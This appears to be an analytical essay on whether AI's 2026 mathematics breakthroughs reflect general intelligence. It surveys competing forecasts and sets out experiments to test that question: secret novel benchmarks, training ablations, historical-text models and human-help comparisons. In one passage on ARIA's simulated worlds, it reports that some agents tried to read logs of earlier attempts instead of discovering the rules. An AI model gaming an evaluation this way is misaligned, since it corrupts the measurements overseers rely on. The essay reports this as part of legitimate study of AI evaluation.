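Some wider outcomes have matched forecasts or fallen short of them. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now, and Todd says they were right. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion below earlier projections. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI were right, but that the growth and job losses expected by those who said it would transform the world have not yet happened.

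### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He draws this conclusion from AI's progress in mathematics in 2026, although he no longer treats an olympiad medal as a sign of AGI. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

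His argument only requires AI research to resemble the kind of mathematics that models are good at. Better AI research would then produce models that are better at everything, even if mathematical skill itself doesn't carry over to law or biology. He thinks the resemblance is close because both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many people had already identified its main ingredient, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier.

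Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. He replies that models solved a Millennium problem without this ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians value a solved conjecture mostly for the ideas it leads to, while a company can use a cheaper way to train a model without a theory of why it works.

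Critics objected that choosing what to measure is the hard part of AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. He also points out that researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating images. He still calls GPT-6 narrow, because it can solve Millennium problems but can't be his video editor. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

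The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. OpenAI's agents, however, still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks these agents can do reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. The OpenAI results are a particular problem for Patel's forecast, because he expects AI research to follow mathematics more closely than any other field.

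### Erdil's longer timeline

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says his main disagreement is about the feedback loop. In the short run, a company's computing power is fixed and its supply of real data is roughly fixed. For research to accelerate explosively, each of many generations of AI would have to find ways to use the same resources far more efficiently. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this, and puts the chance of such an acceleration in the next three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%.

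Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Epoch AI cites him as an example of someone whose timeline is long because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards replacing workers, not because he expects low scores. A forecaster with this view can predict every mathematics result correctly and still have no reason to change the date for full automation.

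Even Erdil's date is earlier than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, though they answered in April and May, before most of the year's famous proofs.

### A warning named in advance

Yudkowsky treats proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign for dangerous AI, the one mathematical result that people had named beforehand. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Nobody can make a bomb directly from that uranium, but the same process might soon produce uranium enriched enough for one.

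In December 2024, he had told people to imagine that AI had just proved the hypothesis and to react immediately, since the news would come eventually. For example, suppose someone thinks transformative AI within five years is 60% likely if the proof arrives by 2027 and 20% likely if it doesn't. If they give the proof a 50% chance, their overall estimate should already be 40%, and the news should raise it by 20 points. If they give the proof only a 5% chance, their estimate should start at 22%, and the news should raise it by 38 points. A large change of mind in November 2026 was reasonable only for people who hadn't expected the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly thinks many people who revised their timelines that month should have done so earlier.

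The calculation includes no basis for the 60% or the 20%. Naming a milestone in advance prevents people from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but it doesn't show that the milestone measures the right thing. Patel named olympiad gold in advance too. People picked the Riemann hypothesis partly because they assumed that only a very general intelligence could prove it, but supporters of the proxy and tool views disagree about whether that is true.

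### How far the ability might extend

Understanding AI raises the possibility that Yudkowsky's reading is completely wrong. The kind of intelligence that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a country could sensibly choose people for its most important jobs by their mathematics results, because people who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard things well. But the country wouldn't get rich by training everyone mainly in mathematics, since too little of the training carries over to other work. Hanson suspects that AI developers are doing something like that training, and that even explosive gains in mathematics and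 code would take decades to spread through the economy.

Economists would expect the number of programmers and their pay to rise if AI made programmers much more productive, and part of his evidence is that neither has noticeably risen. One reader replied that AI agents became clearly useful only about a year ago, so most companies haven't yet planned a year's hiring around them. This makes the lack of economic effects weak evidence about what the models can do.

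Forecasting results are evidence that progress in mathematics can reflect wider ability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he had thought language models might be the wrong tool for predicting politics because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He dropped this objection once they solved important open problems in mathematics. By then, AI forecasters had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on a leading test. Inferring wider ability from mathematics would have been correct in this case, but it took a forecasting test to establish that. Forecasting questions also have clear answers, though these can take months to arrive, so the result may not extend to work that lacks them.

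### Two ways to misread a milestone

When AI reaches a milestone, people are tempted to credit it with every ability a person would have needed to reach it. Traders in prediction markets can overreact in a similar way. In the week after the Riemann proof, they raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) thezvi considers the original 5% too low but calls the rise an overreaction. Even within mathematics, a proof of one famous conjecture is only limited evidence about another that may need quite different ideas.

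The opposite mistake is to dismiss the milestone as unimportant after a model reaches it. The day after OpenAI announced the unit distance result, Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, shared the computer scientist Cal Newport's reasons for scepticism. Like Litt, Newport noted that mathematicians had mostly believed the conjecture. He also compared the model to software that lets architects design more daring buildings but is not itself a better architect.

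The point about mathematicians' beliefs is fair, but it explains a success after the fact, and it did not predict the general theorems that models proved that autumn. Gary Marcus had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who, according to Todd, was one of the few people to predict such progress in mathematics. If sceptics can always say afterwards that a problem AI solved was the kind that suits AI, no result could count against them.

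Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation avoided both mistakes with ARC-AGI-3. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and when Astra came close to one, the foundation maintained that position without playing down the result.

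## Tests that would separate the two views

Anyone testing the proxy view against a rival should say beforehand what each result would show, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with ARC-AGI-3. A result separates two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other.

Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely and is about to learn whether a new model can plan biology experiments well. If success has a probability of 0.3 on the proxy view and 0.2 on the other, success should raise their belief in the proxy view from 50% to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, and failure should lower it to 47%. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, success should raise it to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%, and failure should lower it to 20%.

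If success on a test has a probability of 0.9 under both views, success doesn't favor either one, however impressive it is. Another round of higher scores on many benchmarks would therefore do little to separate the views, since it is likely under both as long as developers work on every subject at once.

Tests can compare the proxy view only with the tool view's claim that the models' skill is narrow, because the tool view's claim about their role doesn't predict any test result.

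### Tasks nobody has practised

The cheapest test builds on Epoch AI's suggestion of an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. Researchers would write a new family of tasks in secret, then choose pairs of models released at about the same time, with one model in each pair clearly better at mathematics. They would publish their predictions before testing the models.

If the proxy view is right, the model that is better at mathematics should usually win on a task that nobody knew about beforehand. If skills are separate, it should win only about half the time, because no developer can have worked on that task. Suppose the proxy view gives the better model a 75% chance of winning in each of twelve independent pairs. Nine wins would then raise a 50% belief in the proxy view to 83%. Seven wins, though still a majority, would lower it to 35%, because seven is closer to the six wins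 expected by chance than to the nine expected on the proxy view. Someone who hadn't written down the 75% beforehand could easily count seven wins as support.

The researchers would also need a mathematics test on which the leading models get clearly different scores. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is now too easy for this, and Bloom's open Erdős problems are too hard.

Epoch AI mentions two difficulties with testing models on unusual tasks. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also probably attract more attention, so a collection of well-known "unusual" tests would be biased towards failures.

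Faulty questions are another danger. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that physicists checked 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the models. One leading model scored about 32% on the original CritPt. On the 54 problems that survived the check, it found the right answer within four attempts 94.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but anyone who had predicted a high physics score from mathematics would have seemed badly wrong because of the test. (Part of the gap between CritPt and newer physics tests may therefore come from bad questions too.)

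ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to this design so far, though nobody seems to have used it to test forecasts made from mathematics scores. Two newer projects could supply suitable tasks. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) puts models in worlds with altered physics, where memorised laws are less useful, and tests four steps of scientific reasoning separately. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, hides rules in simulated worlds and asks agents to discover them. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules, so even a new task needs careful security.

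### One frontier model with mathematics and one without

A more direct experiment would train two frontier-scale models with the same design and the same amount of computing. One model's training data would include the usual mathematics and code, and the other's would replace them with more of everything else. Researchers would then compare the models on work that needs neither subject, such as finding the weak point in a historical argument or working out what a client wants. If mathematics and code build a broad ability, the model trained on them should do clearly better. If they build a narrow one, that model should do no better, and perhaps slightly worse, because it was trained on less of everything else.

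The choice of tasks matters. A copy that can't program would fail at analysing laboratory data just because the job requires programming, and that failure wouldn't be evidence about transfer. The researchers would also have to decide whether a physics paper full of equations counts as mathematics. Zhao and colleagues' disagreement with earlier work over what counts as code shows how much such a choice can change the result.

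Experiments on small models have found some transfer, but a frontier-scale version would be expensive. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk from the time of the 2024 models, Evans put the cost of training one leading model at over $200 million. Evans also suggests a cheaper way to train models with different cut-off dates, in which the developer trains one model part of the way, then copies it and trains the two copies separately. Here, the developer could copy the model after general pre-training and train only one copy further on mathematics and code. This would cost much less, but it would measure only the effect of the later practice.

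Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) provide a partial precedent at a smaller scale in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design and computing budget on web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, but the gap roughly halved when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. A comparison of models trained with and without mathematics would need a similar correction.

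If the two copies did equally well, mathematics training would not be a cause of broad ability. A mathematics score could still indicate broad ability, because good general training might improve both.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis made perhaps the best-known proposal for testing creative insight. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he suggested at an AI summit in New Delhi that developers train a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be AGI. He expects one to pass within a decade.

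Others had proposed similar tests. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed checking whether an AI system with no training on human knowledge could discover from observations of the night sky that the planets orbit the Sun. Evans wanted to see whether a model trained on text up to 1989 could reinvent quantum computing or the web. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposed that researchers work with a model trained on text from before 1930 and keep later terms and ideas out of their prompts.

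Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, expects language models to fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes deduction, which works out what follows from premises, from induction, which finds a pattern in many observations, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's premises, but could not have formed those premises itself, because so little data suggested them. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

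According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the best explanation from a known set, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies only that they can invent a cause that has no template in language.

Researchers could test this prediction by giving a model all of Einstein's premises in one run, some of them in another, and none in a third. Zahavy's argument implies that the model would succeed with all the premises and fail without any.

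The cut-off year determines how much of general relativity the system is given. Einstein proposed in 1907 that someone in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration, and in 1911 he used this idea to calculate how gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore start with one of the theory's most important premises. A 1906 cut-off would better test whether it could arrive at the theory on its own.

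### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained models on historical text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with other models on difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Score |
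|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

A model that barely beats guessing at school science won't discover general relativity whether or not the proxy view is true, so its failure would be almost no evidence for or against that view. A success would be very surprising either way, and the first thing to check would be whether the answer had leaked.

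Talkie has shown a little ability to handle something new. Levine and colleagues gave it a few short programs in Python, a language invented decades after its training text ends, and asked it to write others. One example encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were a single simple line or a small change to an example, so it is a long way from inventing a theory.

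More old text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Evans thinks a modern model might need 50 trillion words, and suggests training a better model on paraphrases written by a model trained only on old text. Machine transcription also introduces errors, and models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Both talkie and TypewriterLM also learned mostly from English, while much of the physics Einstein relied on was in German.

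Leaks are hard to prevent. An early version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and some of his laws. TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a library record. Libraries sometimes date a journal by its first issue, so volumes from the 1960s can be misdated to before 1913. A single page about curved space that leaked this way could spoil an Einstein test.

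Teaching the model to answer questions can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this influenced talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues instead built TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passages.

Researchers could isolate the value of mathematics, which even a perfect Einstein test would not do, by training two copies of a historical model and giving only one of them heavy practice on mathematics known at the time. If that copy needed fewer hints than the other to reach general relativity, it would be strong evidence that mathematical training helps with scientific insight. The experiment is made easier by the fact that a computer can check many mathematical answers without teaching the model any later physics.

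### Disguised and recent discoveries

*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Chinese model trained on text from before 1840, cites earlier work arguing that prompts and fine-tuning don't remove a modern model's anachronisms. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 may therefore be a poor substitute for training a model only on text from before then, though it would be much cheaper.

Another shortcut is to disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why the disguise matters. An open model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence. In one pair, the explanations for why distant exploding stars look faint were dark energy and grey dust. The model was right 87% of the time when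 the episodes kept their names and 48% when they were renamed, where guessing would give 50%.

The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers instead of judging them. Recall probably explains part of the fall in accuracy, but accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the two of the five episodes that were invented as controls, which the model presumably couldn't have remembered from a history book. Familiar words may also help a model reason, so removing them could make a problem harder as well as less recognisable. The model still got Einstein's reinterpretation right every time under the disguise, perhaps because it recognised the episode anyway.

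Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on discoveries too recent for them to know about. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) did something similar with 51 chemistry papers, and found that a system built on a language model could largely rediscover the main ideas of many of them. However, people had first divided each paper into its background, inspirations and hypothesis. GIANTS also does part of the work for the models by giving them the two earlier papers to combine.

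### Letting models choose the problem

Wolf also wants to know whether a model can ask questions that everyone else missed. In a direct test, models and experienced researchers would read the same literature and each submit a few problems or new concepts. Other researchers would work on all of these ideas, with equal resources for each. Experts would judge the results without knowing where each idea came from, and several years later somebody would count how many people had used each idea.

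If the proxy view is right, the models that are best at mathematics should also be good at choosing which problems to work on, including outside mathematics. If their skill is narrow, they should keep choosing worse problems than people do, even after they become much better at solving the problems people choose.

Limiting the number of submissions is important because a model that submits ten thousand ideas will probably include some good ones, but somebody still has to find them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as lying on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and argues that even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations.

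Both ways of judging have problems. Experts may recognise a model's writing style, and they may barely agree with one another, as happened at first with TASTE. Later use is a better measure of value, but it also depends on fashion and publicity, and a famous company's model will get more attention than a doctoral student. Later use can also take a long time to appear, and a count made five years after Galois's death would have found almost no use of his ideas.

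*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) avoids the wait by using older papers. It generates research questions from papers published up to a fixed date, then scores them by what the field did in the next five years. This works only if the model hasn't read the later papers, so models with historical cut-offs are useful here too. The project also looked for tensions between published claims, but only one of its 16 top candidates was a real contradiction, which shows that people still have to check the candidates.

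The ARC Prize Foundation may produce a more general test. It used to say that only humans were capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. After Astra's near-perfect score, the foundation said it was exploring how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation, along with AI systems that improve themselves. It has not explained how it would score innovation, which is harder to score than a game because an innovation may be valuable for achieving something nobody had thought of as a goal.

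In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis asks whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go. Researchers could test this kind of invention by asking models and professional designers for new board games, hiding who made each one, and counting how many groups still play each game a year later. This would be much faster than waiting for evidence to confirm a scientific theory, and the judges wouldn't need training in physics.

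### What counts as a discovery made by AI

In April 2025 Greg Brockman said that top scientists had told OpenAI that its o3 and o4-mini models produced useful new ideas. Two months later, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that such claims would remain disputed. A correct new result is fairly easy to produce by combining known facts, but an interesting one is hard to produce, and researchers' sense of what is interesting depends partly on taste and fashion. Researchers also increasingly develop ideas by going back and forth with a model, which makes it hard to work out afterwards how much credit the model deserves.

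The commentary expressed doubt that an indisputable example would come soon. Less than a year later, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians accepted the result but disagreed about how deep its idea was. The commentary had correctly anticipated this kind of disagreement, though it was too pessimistic about the results.

Much of the dispute could be avoided if people agreed on four conditions before a result arrived:

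- The result is correct, according to a checked proof or a repeated experiment.
- It is new, even compared with unpublished work that the model might have seen.
- Specialists wanted it beforehand, or other people use it afterwards.
- A complete record shows which ideas came from the model and which from people.

The unit distance proof does well on all four, although OpenAI has not published everything about how the model worked. The Riemann proof clearly meets the first three, but Alpöge supplied the opening ideas, so it is a joint discovery. The enzyme system that Claude agents found does much worse, because both its novelty and the amount of human guidance are in dispute.

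RAND describes a higher standard. To show understanding convincingly, a model would have to produce a new concept, such as natural selection, that people can grasp once someone explains it and can then build on. This standard is too strict to define discovery, because it would exclude much of what human scientists discover, but it describes well the evidence that is still missing.

### Taking human help away

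A record of who did what can establish who deserves credit for one discovery, but researchers need an experiment to learn what would have happened without the people. They could collect 160 open problems, assign 40 at random to each of four levels of help, and use the same model and computing budget wherever a model takes part.

| Who works on the problem | Solved, outcome A | Solved, outcome B |
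|---|---|---|
| Expert and model together | 20 | 20 |
| Model with one opening idea from an expert | 18 | 9 |
| Model with only the problem statement | 17 | 2 |
| Expert alone | 2 | 2 |

In outcome A, the expert adds very little, as we would expect from models this good at mathematics if the proxy view is right. In outcome B, the model is an excellent tool but needs someone to direct it. If a company announced only the 20 joint successes, the headlines would be the same in both cases.

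The closest controlled comparison so far is the study of automated safety researchers, in which starting from a human's idea made little difference. Claude's earlier failure on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that Alpöge's ideas mattered in that work, but this is a single uncontrolled case.

The results would depend heavily on the experts, and a bad opening idea could send the model in the wrong direction. People also help in less visible ways, such as writing the software that tells a model to criticise its drafts or turning a vague puzzle into an exact statement. Bilder's rule about prompts is also useful here, because someone who knows the answer can unintentionally include a hint in the question.

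The experiment could also include a fifth level, in which the model chooses the problem as well. Counting solutions would no longer work, because the model could choose easy problems. Experts would instead have to judge the value of the results without knowing who chose each problem, and they should compare the model's results with those on problems that people chose.
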